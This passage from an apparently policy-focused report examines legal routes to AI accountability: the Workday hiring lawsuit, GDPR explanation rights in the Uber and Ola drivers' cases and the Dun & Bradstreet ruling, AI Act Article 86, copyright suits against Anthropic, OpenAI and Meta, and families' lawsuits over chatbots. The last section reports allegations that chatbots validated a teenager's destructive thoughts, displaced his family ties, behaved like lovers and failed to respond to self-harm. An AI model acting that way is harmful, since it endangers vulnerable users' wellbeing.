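The lawsuit reaches further than the audit law. It targets Workday, a vendor with no duties under Local Law 144, and includes age and disability, which the audits don't have to cover. Through discovery, the applicants can demand evidence that Workday would prefer to keep private. If they win, they could receive compensation, and the court could order Workday to change its tools.

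Suing together also gives the applicants more bargaining power than each would have alone. The age claim covers people rejected since September 2020, and Workday's software has reportedly handled 1.1 billion rejections, according to AI Law Wiki's *Mobley v Workday Inc*. Even if a tiny fraction of those people joined, Workday would have far more at stake than in a suit over one man's lost wages.

The applicants can also sue whatever the government's priorities are. The EEOC supported Mobley early in the case, but in April 2025 President Trump ordered the EEOC and the Justice Department to stop using disparate impact to enforce civil rights laws. The order did not take away Mobley's own claim, and Lin certified the collective action three weeks later.

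But five years after Mobley first complained to the EEOC, no court had decided whether Workday's tools discriminate. The applicants had won the right to continue their case, but they had not won any compensation. Information they obtain through discovery may also stay confidential, whereas anyone can read a published audit before applying for a job.

The applicants suing Workday could still lose their age discrimination claim. According to HR Dive, Workday argued in January 2026 that the federal age discrimination law does not let job applicants bring disparate impact claims, as two federal appeals courts have held. If a higher court agreed, applicants would need to rely on other laws or prove that Workday intended to discriminate.

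Changes to Local Law 144 could give applicants some of the lawsuit's benefits without years of litigation. Wright and colleagues recommend that the law cover every tool that scores or ranks applicants, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Like Gerchick and colleagues, they also want employers to submit their audits to a central public repository. With both changes, if an employer used such a tool and its audit was missing from the repository, that would be good evidence of a violation.

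The city could also let applicants ask a court to order a missing audit. That claim would be much simpler than Mobley's, because an applicant would only have to prove that the employer used the tool without an audit, not that the tool discriminated against her.

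## Uber and Ola drivers and the European right to an explanation

A job applicant in New York who suspects that hiring software is biased has to look for an audit that the employer may never have published. In the European Union, she could demand an explanation of her rejection from the company under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola were among the first to test in court how much the law entitles people to know.

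### What a person can demand

The GDPR's duties fall mainly on the "controller", the company or public body that decides why and how to use someone's personal data. Article 15 lets anyone ask a controller whether it holds data about them and obtain a copy. The controller normally has a month to reply and cannot charge for the first copy.

Article 22 covers decisions that a computer makes alone and that have legal or similarly significant effects, such as the automatic refusal of a loan. A company can make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person put their case to a human and contest the decision. People can hardly do so without knowing the reasons, so Article 15 also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

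If the company refuses, she can complain to a national data protection authority or go to court. She can also claim compensation for harm caused by a breach. She therefore has an enforceable claim backed by a public authority, a combination that the American laws on frontier AI lack.

But a company can avoid explaining its logic under Article 15 by showing that an employee made the decision. Uber relied on this argument.

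### Thirteen drivers in Amsterdam

The drivers sued in Amsterdam because Uber and Ola had their European headquarters in the Netherlands, according to Pitane Blue, a Dutch transport news site. Most of the drivers worked in Britain and belonged to the App Drivers & Couriers Union. Worker Info Exchange, a non-profit that helps workers obtain and pool their data, supported the lawsuits. *Drivers in Europe net big data rights win against Uber and Ola* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2023) lists three cases, involving four, six and three drivers.

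Uber had accused the four drivers in the first case of fraud and closed their accounts. The drivers had no personal contact with the company beforehand and lost significant income, according to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, a summary of the appeal ruling. They wanted to know what they had supposedly done. The other drivers wanted to understand the systems that managed their daily work. Ola, for example, gave each driver a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", WageIndicator reports.

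| Case | District court, March 2021 | Court of appeal, April 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Uber: closed accounts | Uber's staff had made the decisions, so Uber did not have to explain an automated process | The staff's role had been little more than symbolic, so Uber had to explain |
| Uber: matching drivers with passengers, fares and ratings | Uber could refuse most of the requests | These were automated decisions that significantly affected drivers |
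| Ola: fraud scores, earning profiles and allocation of trips | Ola had to disclose the scores and profiles | Ola also had to explain how it allocated trips |

The drivers achieved little against Uber in the first round, but Pitane Blue reports that the district court rejected Uber's argument that they were abusing the GDPR by using it for purposes other than protecting their data. Accepting that argument could have ended the litigation.

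A month later, in a separate case, the same court ordered Uber to reinstate dismissed drivers (UK Human Rights Blog, *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm*, 2021). The order shows that Article 22 can in principle get someone's work back, but Uber had not defended the case, so the court ruled without hearing its side.

On appeal, the companies argued that the information was a trade secret. The court held that they could not use trade secrets to withhold information relevant to explaining an algorithm's decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). The companies also argued that explaining fraud allegations would weaken their security. This concern is reasonable, since a fraudster who knows what triggers an alert can avoid it, but the court rejected the argument, according to Privacy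 International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*. That title is misleading because the rulings were about data.

The drivers did not get their explanation immediately after winning the appeal. In October 2023, a court found that Uber had still not complied in the cases of two drivers, one from Britain and one from Portugal. Eurofound reports that the court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay. The penalties were payable to the drivers, unlike fines under New York City's audit law, which go to the city.

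It is unclear what Uber and Ola finally handed over. The companies owed the explanations to individual drivers, so they had no duty to publish them.

### What the drivers could do with the rulings

A driver who knows why Uber closed his account can show the accusation is wrong if, for example, the software mistook a detour around roadworks for an attempt to inflate the fare. He can then ask Uber to reopen the account or sue for his lost income. Data on working time and pay could also support a claim under employment law. The UK Supreme Court ruled in February 2021 that Uber drivers were workers and so entitled to the minimum wage, and a driver needs records of his hours to calculate what he is owed.

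The daily penalty also improved the two drivers' bargaining position. Each week of delay cost Uber €28,000, which gave it a reason to offer them a settlement. That was still trivial for a company with revenue of about $100 million a day in 2023. Uber had more to lose from the precedent, since thousands of other drivers could ask for the same explanation.

The union and Worker Info Exchange made that threat more credible. A single driver could not easily have paid for three years of litigation over a secret score. Both organisations were also repeat players in Galanter's sense, and could use what they learned from one case in the next. *Data Subject Rights as a Tool for Platform Worker Resistance*, an academic chapter on the cases, calls them a "prime example" of workers using data rights in an unconventional way.

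Pooling also helps after the companies reply. A driver who received £9 for a trip cannot tell from his own records whether Uber would have paid someone else £10. If 500 drivers combine their records, an analyst can compare similar trips and look for unexplained differences in pay.

This is still much weaker than an audit. Drivers who send in their records may differ from those who don't, which could distort the comparison. An auditor with access to the pricing system could run the same trip through it twice, changing only the driver's profile, and see whether the fare changed. Article 15 does not let drivers or their union run such a test. Workers also need to know what data exists to ask the right questions, and the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre reports that they still found this difficult after the rulings.

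### An explanation of a credit score

The Amsterdam rulings did not settle for the whole EU what counts as a sufficient explanation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, addressed that question in a case about a mobile phone contract.

A phone company refused an Austrian customer, identified only as CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found her too great a risk. Yet the score that the agency later sent her showed very good credit standing. It told her only that it had given certain social and demographic data "equal weighting". The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) records what she had to do to get a better answer:

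1. She complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain its logic.
2. The agency challenged the order and lost in October 2019.
3. It provided no further information, but the city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the court's decision, decided that it had already explained enough.
4. CK sued again, and the court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency should disclose.
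5. The Vienna court referred the legal questions to the CJEU, which ruled in February 2025.

The expert wanted the agency to give CK the mathematical formula, the data about her that it had used and the value it had assigned to each factor. He also wanted a list of other scores calculated with the same rule during the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answer.

The CJEU instead held that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to a person's data, in a form she can understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. But a company cannot refuse to explain a decision because the process is complicated.

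The CJEU suggested that a company could tell the person how far different personal data would have changed the result. A credit agency might write that an applicant would have passed if she had lived at her address for three years instead of one. She could then correct a wrong date or decide whether to apply again later. The explanation would not show her whether the system treats women worse than men, unless the agency also said what would have happened if she had been a man.

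The words "actually applied" matter in CK's case because the explanation she received did not fit the result. If the phone company had acted on a different score, the agency would have to explain the difference. But CK cannot easily check a new explanation herself, so she would depend on the data protection authority or a court to examine the agency's evidence, more than five years after she first won.

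### Who decides what stays secret

Dun & Bradstreet had also claimed that its method was a trade secret. Austrian law generally denied people access to their data when that would reveal a trade secret. The CJEU ruled that a country cannot decide in advance that trade secrets generally override the right of access.

A company that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or court. The authority or court weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's interest in understanding the decision, and determines how much she may see. It might let her read a summary of the main factors but keep the exact weights confidential.

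This is a good answer to the objection that disclosure rights destroy trade secrets, because the information goes first to officials, and the GDPR binds data protection authorities' staff to professional secrecy even after they leave. EU rules for trade secret lawsuits show how a court can go further without publishing anything. It can restrict documents and hearings to a few people, as long as these include at least one person from each side and their lawyers.

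The procedure also removes a conflict of interest that remains in the embedded evaluations at Anthropic and OpenAI, where the developer usually decides what to redact. Under the CJEU's ruling, someone with no stake in the outcome makes that decision.

The protection depends on the body that applies it. An authority with few technical staff may accept a company's description of its own system. A leak of trade secrets could do lasting damage to a business. A company with something to hide may also claim secrecy over almost everything, knowing that each dispute will take months. The CJEU's ruling doesn't set a deadline for resolving them.

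### From credit scores to general-purpose models

An employer that has a large language model reject job applicants without human review must be able to explain those decisions, even if nobody fully understands the model. Asking the model for its reasons would not be enough, because the reasons it gives may differ from what produced its answer.

The employer could use the method the CJEU suggested by submitting the same application 100 times with the applicant's real age of 55 and 100 times with an age of 35. If the model accepted 40 of the first group and 70 of the second, the applicant would learn that her age may have contributed to her rejection. The employer would need only ordinary access to the model, so the test would not reveal the developer's secrets.

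In most cases, the ruling probably reaches no further than this. The applicant's claim is against the company that controls the use of her data, which would usually be the employer, and it doesn't entitle her to the developer's safety tests or training methods. But in 2023, the CJEU held that a credit agency's score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. That holding might also cover some vendors whose hiring software scores applicants.

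An AI developer may owe an explanation when it makes decisions about people itself. If it automatically closes a customer's account for suspected misuse and the closure seriously affects her, she is in much the same position as the Uber drivers.

The right does not cover many of the dangers that developers' safety promises address. If a model helps someone design a biological weapon, the people at risk have not been the subject of an automated decision. Services Australia could not have used Article 22 either, because the agent that entered its website was not deciding anything about an individual. People injured in such incidents would need other laws, such as Europe's new product liability rules.

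### The AI Act's own right to an explanation

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act covers some decisions that the GDPR's right to an explanation does not cover. It applies to systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, except those for critical infrastructure (European Commission, *Article 86*). The list includes uses in employment, education and access to essential services.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
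|---|---|---|
| Who has to explain | The controller of the personal data | The organisation using the AI system |
| Which decisions | Fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions with such effects based on a listed high-risk system's output, if the person thinks they harm her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What it has to explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

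The main advantage of Article 86 is that the right still applies when an employee makes the final decision. If Uber's staff had genuinely reviewed the fraud alerts, the four drivers would have had a weak claim to an explanation under the GDPR, but they might have been entitled to one under Article 86.

An analysis published by AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that Article 86 may have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and overlaps with the GDPR. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The European consumer organisation BEUC, which campaigned for Article 86, wants explanations that let people challenge decisions effectively. BEUC's *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) warns that without them, people cannot tell whether a decision was fair.

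It is also unclear when people can start using Article 86. The AI Act became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. Shortly before that, the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, but the amendments on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, do not include Article 86 among the postponed provisions. Formally, the right has therefore applied since August.

But the postponed rules include those that classify systems as high-risk. For the uses covered by Article 86, these rules start on 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). An employer could argue that its software does not legally count as high-risk until then, so the employer owes no explanation. An applicant could reply that the legislators changed the start date of some provisions but not of Article 86. Both arguments are plausible, and a court may have to choose between them.

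Under the amendments, the Act will also generally apply to high-risk systems already in use before the new date only if their design changes significantly. An employer that introduces hiring software in 2027 and never substantially updates it might claim a lasting exemption from Article 86. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* confirms that this exemption extends to later copies of the same model of system. Public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case.

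Developers of general-purpose models may also try to keep their models out of the high-risk category. Under draft guidance from the Commission, they would have to exclude high-risk uses consistently in their technical documents, marketing and contracts, according to Paul, Weiss' *Next stop on the Digital Omnibus*. An employer that ignored such an exclusion and used the model to select staff should still owe applicants an explanation, because Article 86 places the duty on the user of the system. However, the developer might give the employer little help in providing one.

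### The proposal to narrow access requests

The European Commission has separately proposed changes to the GDPR, including one that would let companies refuse a request, or charge for it, if the person is abusing the right of access for purposes other than protecting their data. Uber made essentially this argument against the drivers in 2021 and lost.

The change would also restrict requests that the law now allows. In 2023, the CJEU held that a patient could obtain a free copy of his medical records even though he wanted them for a possible claim against his dentist. Under the proposal, the dentist could at least argue that the request was abusive. Employers could make the same argument against a union collecting pay data for negotiations.

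Companies do have some grounds for complaint. An access request is easy to send, but answering one can take days of staff time, and someone could file hundreds just to extract a payment. The EU's data protection bodies accept that clearer rules on abuse would help. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, they want the test for abuse to be whether the requester has an abusive intention, not whether the request has a purpose other than data protection. That test would cover someone who demands money to withdraw a request, but not a driver who wants to check his pay.

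A 2025 commentary on the constitutional law site Verfassungsblog urges legislators to reject or significantly amend the restriction. It argues that the Commission listened to industry associations representing American technology companies and German landlords without doing a sound independent analysis of the problem.

EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, says another proposed change, to Article 22, would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. EDRi warns that automated decisions could then become the default in areas such as employment and credit. People would keep the right to contest these decisions, but would have a weaker basis for objecting to the automation itself.

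The European Parliament and the member states were still considering the proposal in spring 2026, according to the European Parliament's *The Digital Omnibus Regulation Proposal*. If it passed unchanged, it would put Worker Info Exchange and the union at particular risk, because they rely on combining many individual requests for a shared purpose.

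## Copyright owners' lawsuits over training data

The European right to an explanation covers decisions about a person, so it doesn't help a novelist who wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books. In the United States, she can use copyright law, which lets owners sue anyone who copies their work without permission. Authors, newspapers and music publishers have filed dozens of such suits against AI developers. OpenAI has also made a voluntary commitment to copyright owners about training data.

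### The tool that OpenAI promised

On 7 May 2024, OpenAI announced that it was developing Media Manager, a tool that would let creators identify their works and say whether the company could train models on them. *OpenAI is touting a new plan to protect creator works* (Goldman, 2024) reported that OpenAI planned to release the tool by 2025. One musician objected on X that an opt-out did nothing about the work OpenAI had already taken.

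OpenAI did not release its opt-out tool by the deadline, according to PetaPixel's *OpenAI Fails to Deliver Opt-Out System for Photographers* (2025). *OpenAI Failed to Deliver Opt-out Tool* (2025) quotes a former employee who told TechCrunch, "I don't think it was a priority", and who could not remember anyone working on it.

OpenAI may have underestimated how hard the tool would be to build. Recognising altered copies of millions of works across the internet is difficult, and software is often late. But a photographer who had waited for the tool could not demand it, or even an explanation of what had gone wrong. Even if OpenAI had delivered it on time, she would not have learned which of her pictures the company had already used.

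### How discovery works

Copyright owners who sued could demand that kind of information through discovery, the evidence-gathering stage of an American lawsuit. Requests must be relevant to a claim or defence and proportionate to the needs of the case. A claimant can request documents, send written questions that the company must answer under oath, question its staff in person and subpoena outsiders. If the company refuses, the judge can order it to comply and punish disobedience, for example by treating a disputed fact as proven.

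A claimant's complaint must contain enough facts to make the claim plausible, and judges often postpone discovery until they have decided whether it does. Someone with only a vague suspicion may therefore never see the evidence that would confirm it.

A protective order limits who can see the company's secrets and what they can use them for. It typically lets the company label documents as confidential, and it may restrict the most sensitive ones to the claimant's lawyers and independent experts, so she might never see them herself. But the company cannot withhold a relevant document just because it contains a trade secret.

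*Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (Nelson, Geman and colleagues, 2026), the plaintiffs' lawyers' request for approval of the settlement in *Bartz v. Anthropic*, describes how much evidence was gathered in that suit by three authors. The lawyers made 186 requests for documents, and Anthropic handed over more than 80,000 documents with over two million pages, as well as hundreds of gigabytes of internal messages and other files. The two sides took 20 depositions, in which lawyers question witnesses under oath. The witnesses included several of Anthropic's co-founders and the people who had downloaded the books. The plaintiffs' lawyers also subpoenaed OpenAI, Google and Amazon.

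Discovery was expensive and contentious. The two sides took 17 disputes about evidence to the judge. Anthropic sent the authors 263 requests for documents, more than they had sent the company. The novelist Andrea Bartz searched through a decade of contracts and correspondence to answer Anthropic's requests.

### Inspecting the training data

Training data is too large and too valuable for a developer to hand over like ordinary documents, so lawyers inspect it under supervision. In *Bartz*, the court approved a protocol for inspecting Anthropic's training data and source code. In *Tremblay v. OpenAI*, an earlier suit by authors, OpenAI agreed to let the authors' lawyers and experts examine training data at its offices, on a secured computer without internet access.

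Inspecting training data in a lawsuit is in effect an audit, and it has some of the weaknesses of other audits. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that an inspector might search the data only for exact passages from a book, which would miss paraphrases, translations and copies with typing errors. The paper also cites research in which language models reproduced passages even though the training data did not contain those word sequences. An inspector therefore needs technical help to decide what counts as finding the book.

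The inspector also works on equipment the developer controls. In November 2024, lawyers for the New York Times and the Daily News told a court that OpenAI's engineers had erased search results from one of the machines set aside for the newspapers' searches. The lawyers said that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours on the searches, and that they had no reason to think the erasure was deliberate. OpenAI recovered much of the data, but without the original file names and folders, so the newspapers had to redo a lot of the work.

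### Twenty million conversations

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023. Its case is now one of 16 copyright suits against OpenAI that the courts have combined, according to the National Law Review (2026). The newspapers wanted to know what ChatGPT told its users as well as what had gone into the model, so they asked for a large sample of the tens of billions of conversations that OpenAI keeps.

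OpenAI agreed to prepare a sample of 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, but then proposed to search the sample and hand over only the conversations involving the plaintiffs' works. Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered it to produce the whole sample. OpenAI objected in a letter that it knew of no court "ordering wholesale production of personal information at this scale" (quoted in Bloomberg Law, *OpenAI Balks at Order to Produce 20 Million ChatGPT Logs*, 2025).

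On 5 January 2026, District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026) reports that he found Wang had given enough weight to privacy. Wang had relied on the removal of identifying details, the limited size of the sample and the protective order. She also thought conversations without newspaper text could be relevant to OpenAI's defence, because they show what else people use ChatGPT for.

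The whole sample is much more useful to the newspapers than OpenAI's selection would have been. If one conversation in 100,000 reproduced a large part of a news article, the sample would contain about 200 such conversations, enough to estimate the true rate to within about 15%. If OpenAI ran the search and its software missed half of them, the newspapers would get 100 and could not discover the error.

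OpenAI's privacy objection still has some merit, because someone who has told a chatbot about her illness or divorce could still be identified after names and email addresses are removed. The users are affected parties too, and they had no lawyer in the dispute. The protective order keeps the conversations from the newspapers' reporters and the public, but it doesn't give users a choice about disclosure.

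### Pirated books and a split ruling

Bartz and fellow authors Charles Graeber and Kirk Wallace Johnson sued Anthropic in August 2024 over a collection of pirated books, but the case was eventually decided by other collections. Nelson and colleagues write that Anthropic resisted their enquiries and then revealed, just before two crucial rounds of argument, that it had also downloaded books from the pirate libraries Library Genesis and Pirate Library Mirror. Nelson and colleagues were lawyers asking a judge to approve their settlement, so they had a reason to emphasise the obstacles. But Anthropic later agreed to a list of the works it had downloaded from the two libraries. According to Thubron, in *Anthropic's landmark $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors wins final court approval*, court documents indicated that Anthropic had collected more than seven million pirated books.

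Anthropic relied on fair use, a defence that permits some copying without the owner's permission. Courts consider the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much the defendant copied and the effect on the market for the original. In June 2025, Judge William Alsup ruled that it was fair use to train Claude on books, and to buy printed books, cut off their bindings and scan them. But he refused to excuse downloading and keeping pirated copies, and left that claim for a trial in December.

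The authors had therefore lost the argument about training and kept a claim about how Anthropic got the books. In the Associated Press' *Judge Approves a $1.5B Anthropic Settlement Over Books Used to Train Claude* (2026), Anthropic's deputy general counsel presents the ruling as showing "that training AI on books is fair use under copyright law". The ruling is one trial judge's view, and because the parties settled, no appeals court will review it in this case.

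### How a pirated book came to be worth $3,000

Three weeks later, Alsup certified a class action, in which a few named people sue on behalf of everyone with the same claim and the result binds all members who do not opt out. By contrast, the applicants suing Workday over age discrimination had to join individually.

The class covered owners of books that Anthropic had downloaded from the two libraries, but only if the book had a standard identification number and its owner had registered the copyright in time. Anthropic opposed certification partly because nobody had a list of the owners. The authors' experts spent thousands of hours matching catalogues and registration records, and the final list had 482,460 works.

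Registration mattered because it lets owners seek statutory damages, an amount per work within limits set by Congress, without proving what they lost. The usual minimum is $750 a work, and the maximum for deliberate infringement is $150,000. If Anthropic had persuaded a jury that it infringed innocently, the award could have fallen to $200 a work.

| Amount per work | Total for 482,460 works |
|---|---|
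| $10, a used copy | $4.8 million |
| $200, minimum for innocent infringement | $96 million |
| $750, usual minimum | $362 million |
| $3,109, the settlement | $1.5 billion |
| $150,000, maximum for deliberate infringement | $72.4 billion |

The scenario in the first row is plausible. Alsup noted that Anthropic could lawfully have bought a used book for $1 and scanned it, and said that damages might have been as low as "$1 or $5 or $10". If owners had been able to claim only the price of a used copy, the whole case would have been worth less than the $101.5 million the judge awarded their lawyers.

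Class certification made the claim affordable. The authors' lawyers had about $2.6 million in expenses, not counting their own time. No author would spend that much to recover a few thousand dollars for one book, but across all the works in the class action, the expenses came to about $5.50 per work.

Certification also increased Anthropic's risk by combining almost half a million claims into a single trial. A large company can usually average its wins and losses over many cases, but Anthropic no longer could. The maximum award was $72 billion, so a 2% chance of it alone had an expected cost of $1.4 billion. A judge would probably have reduced an award that large, but Anthropic could not be sure by how much.

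The timing of the negotiations supports this explanation. The two sides tried mediation from late May 2025 but failed to agree. Alsup issued his split ruling in June and certified the class on 17 July. Anthropic asked both the trial court and the appeal court to halt the case. The trial court refused, and the appeal court had not yet decided when Anthropic signed a settlement on 25 August. Anthropic agreed to pay only after both the ruling on pirated books and the class certification, which came too close together for anyone to say how much each contributed to the settlement.

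### What the authors received

Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín, who took over the case after Alsup retired, approved the settlement on 20 July 2026. Owners had claimed 91% of the works, and the money for unclaimed works goes to the claimants. Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) calculates a payment of about $3,127 per claimed work after fees and costs. By default, an author whose publisher still holds the rights splits the payment equally with the publisher. Authors of unregistered books get nothing, and some blame their publishers for failing to register the books.

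Anthropic must also destroy its files from the two pirate libraries. It has stated that none of its commercially released models were trained on them, so it paid for downloading and keeping the books, not for training on them. The owners gave up only claims about past downloading, so they can still sue if Claude reproduces their work.

Several appeals followed. Most came from law firms that wanted a share of the fees, and one came from an author unhappy with the payments and the exclusion of unregistered books. According to the official settlement website, Anthropic Copyright Settlement, the first payments, about 70% of each award, were expected to go out in the week of 23 November 2026. Anthropic's last instalment is due in September 2027.

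About 100 authors and publishers opted out and have filed their own suits. Music publishers are separately seeking $3 billion from Anthropic over more than 20,000 songs and other works, close to the statutory maximum of $150,000 per work. Thubron reports that suits against OpenAI, Meta and Google were also continuing in July 2026.

### The authors who lost against Meta

Two days after Alsup's ruling on fair use, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the novelist Richard Kadrey and the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama models on pirated copies of their books. Chhabria ruled for Meta on the training claim.

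The authors had argued that Llama could reproduce their text and that Meta had deprived them of licence fees for training. Chhabria rejected both arguments. In tests, the models had reproduced no more than 50 words in a row from the authors' books, and he held that copyright did not entitle the authors to a market in training licences.

Chhabria thought a third argument could often succeed, that a model can flood the market with competing books and so reduce sales of the originals. Alsup had dismissed the same idea, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce more competing books. But the authors suing Meta had barely raised the argument and had no meaningful evidence of lost sales. Chhabria stressed that his ruling meant only that these authors had made the wrong arguments, not that Meta's conduct was lawful.

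Discovery alone could not have filled this gap. It gave the authors internal Meta messages about pirate libraries, but evidence of lost sales would have had to come largely from publishers, booksellers and economists. An audit right would have the same limit, because an auditor inside a company cannot see harm that occurs elsewhere.

Meta also had much less at stake than Anthropic. The ruling affected only the 13 authors, because Chhabria had not certified a class. If each had owned five eligible books, they could have won at most $9.75 million in statutory damages. The ruling did not resolve their claim that Meta had illegally shared pirated books with others while downloading them.

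### Do lawsuits make developers more secretive?

A developer that sees what Anthropic paid has a reason to reveal as little as possible about its training data. This is a serious objection to giving people the right to sue, because it suggests that the threat of a lawsuit could undermine the openness that other laws try to create.

Since January 2026, California's AB 2013 has required developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether it contains copyrighted material and whether they bought or licensed the data. Shen and colleagues argue that a developer may rationally prefer to break this law, since an honest summary could help copyright owners sue. AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. The attorney general can probably act under the state's Unfair Competition Law, but the maximum penalty is $2,500 per violation, which is less than Anthropic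 paid per book in its copyright settlement.

Even if a court counted many violations, the developer would still have an incentive to avoid an honest summary. A summary that raised the chance of a $1.5 billion payout by one percentage point would cost the developer $15 million on average, as much as the maximum penalty for 6,000 violations.

Developers' disclosures fit this prediction fairly well. OpenAI says in its summary that it uses "publicly available data", data from partners, and information from users and trainers. In a brief statement covering all its generative AI services, Google says that its datasets may include copyrighted material. An author could not learn from either document whether the company used her book. xAI sued to block the law, arguing that the law forces it to reveal trade secrets and to speak against its will.

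However, fear of lawsuits is only one possible cause. Companies also want to keep their methods from competitors. And after industry groups objected to the bill, legislators changed the required "description" of the data to a "high-level summary", so the law may require only a vague answer. Of the three large developers that Shen and colleagues examined, Anthropic published the most detailed summary, even though it had just agreed to the largest known copyright settlement. This is limited evidence, since it comes from one company that had already settled its biggest claim, but it suggests that the threat of lawsuits doesn't always keep developers silent.

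The objection is strongest against a disclosure law with weak penalties. It applies less to discovery, where a company that hides evidence risks losing the case, and the other side can question its staff and subpoena its partners. Lawsuits may well have made developers' public statements less informative, but they also uncovered the facts about Anthropic's pirate libraries, which no public summary had revealed.

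Legislators could reduce the conflict by making it more expensive for developers to withhold information about their training data. The European Union's AI Act allows fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover for breaking its transparency rules. Legislators could also require a more useful disclosure. Shen and colleagues conclude that creators need to be able to ask whether a particular work is in the training data. No current law requires developers to answer that question. Authors' lawsuit against Anthropic led to a settlement that provides something close to such an answer for two pirate libraries, because anyone can search its list of works online.

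### No say over safety

The copyright suits have not given anyone a say over safety. The settlement doesn't require Anthropic to test a model, delay a release or give an auditor access. Under Alsup's ruling, the company can still buy a novel, scan it and train on it without asking the author.

Discovery was also limited to evidence relevant to the authors' claim, which included where the books came from but not whether Claude could help someone make a weapon. If their lawyers had come across alarming test results among the two million pages, a standard protective order would have barred them from using the results outside the lawsuit.

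Most people harmed by an unsafe model would not have the same leverage as copyright owners. Congress has set minimum damages for infringing the copyright in a registered book, and the owner can collect them without proving any loss. It has set no minimum damages for releasing a dangerous model, so an injured person generally has to prove both her loss and that the model caused it.

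## Families' lawsuits over chatbots and Europe's new rule on evidence

In the United States, Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI, and Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI, each alleging that a defective or carelessly designed chatbot led to their child's death. In Europe, a new directive will make it easier to prove that a product is defective, because courts will presume a defect if the maker withholds evidence about the product.

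### The two families' claims

Character.AI runs an app on which people talk to invented characters. Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide in February 2024, aged 14, after months of conversations with chatbots on the app. In October 2024 Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google. Gulf News' *Google, Character.AI agree to settle suits involving teen suicide* reports that Google had licensed the company's technology for $2.7 billion and hired the founders. Garcia alleged that the app lacked measures to stop a child forming an inappropriate relationship with a chatbot, and that it did not respond adequately when her son expressed thoughts of self-harm, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms* (2026).

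Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, and his parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his most destructive thoughts and worked to displace his ties to his family (Calvert, 2026, *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues*). OpenAI denies causing his death. It points to problems he already had and says ChatGPT directed him more than 100 times to crisis lines and people he trusted. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, which listed the case among the suits OpenAI faced in November 2026, quotes the company blaming his "misuse" of the product.

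Both families relied on three main legal theories:

- *Defective design*: the product was unreasonably dangerous as built, for example because it had no effective age checks. In its strict form, this claim does not require proof that the company was careless.
- *Failure to warn*: the company did not tell users or parents about a danger it knew of or should have known of.
- *Negligence*: the company did not take reasonable care.

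All three also require proof of causation, which is difficult after a suicide because it may have many causes. The 100 referrals help OpenAI's defence because they suggest that its safeguards often worked. But they also suggest that its software repeatedly detected that a boy was in danger, and his parents can ask why it then continued the conversation.

### Product or speech

Character.AI asked the court to dismiss Garcia's case on free speech grounds. Courthouse News reports that the company cited earlier suits blaming suicides on an Ozzy Osbourne song and on the game Dungeons and Dragons, and that its lawyer wrote, "The medium makes no difference."

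On 21 May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case proceed. Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide* reports that she treated the app as a product to the extent that the claims arose from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app". This distinction is easier to apply to some of Garcia's complaints, since a court can decide whether an app should check ages or alert parents without judging anything a chatbot wrote. It is harder to apply to the complaint that the chatbots behaved like lovers, because they did so through what they wrote.

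According to the Free Speech Center, Conway also said she was "not prepared" to hold "at this stage" that the chatbots' output was speech, though she accepted that the company could assert its users' right to receive it. She dismissed a claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress but allowed the product liability claims against all the defendants, including Google (Futurism).

*Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free speech organisation FIRE, calls Conway's treatment of the First Amendment "cursory". Calvert, who also thinks the Constitution protects chatbot output, writes that such protection would defeat most negligence claims unless the output met the Supreme Court's demanding test for incitement to violence. Because the parties settled, no appeals court will decide in this case whether chatbot output is protected. Conway's ruling does not bind other judges. It also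 did not establish that the app caused the death, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes the claimant's factual allegations are true.

The ruling still improved Garcia's bargaining position, since the defendants now faced discovery and a possible jury trial.

### Who saw the evidence

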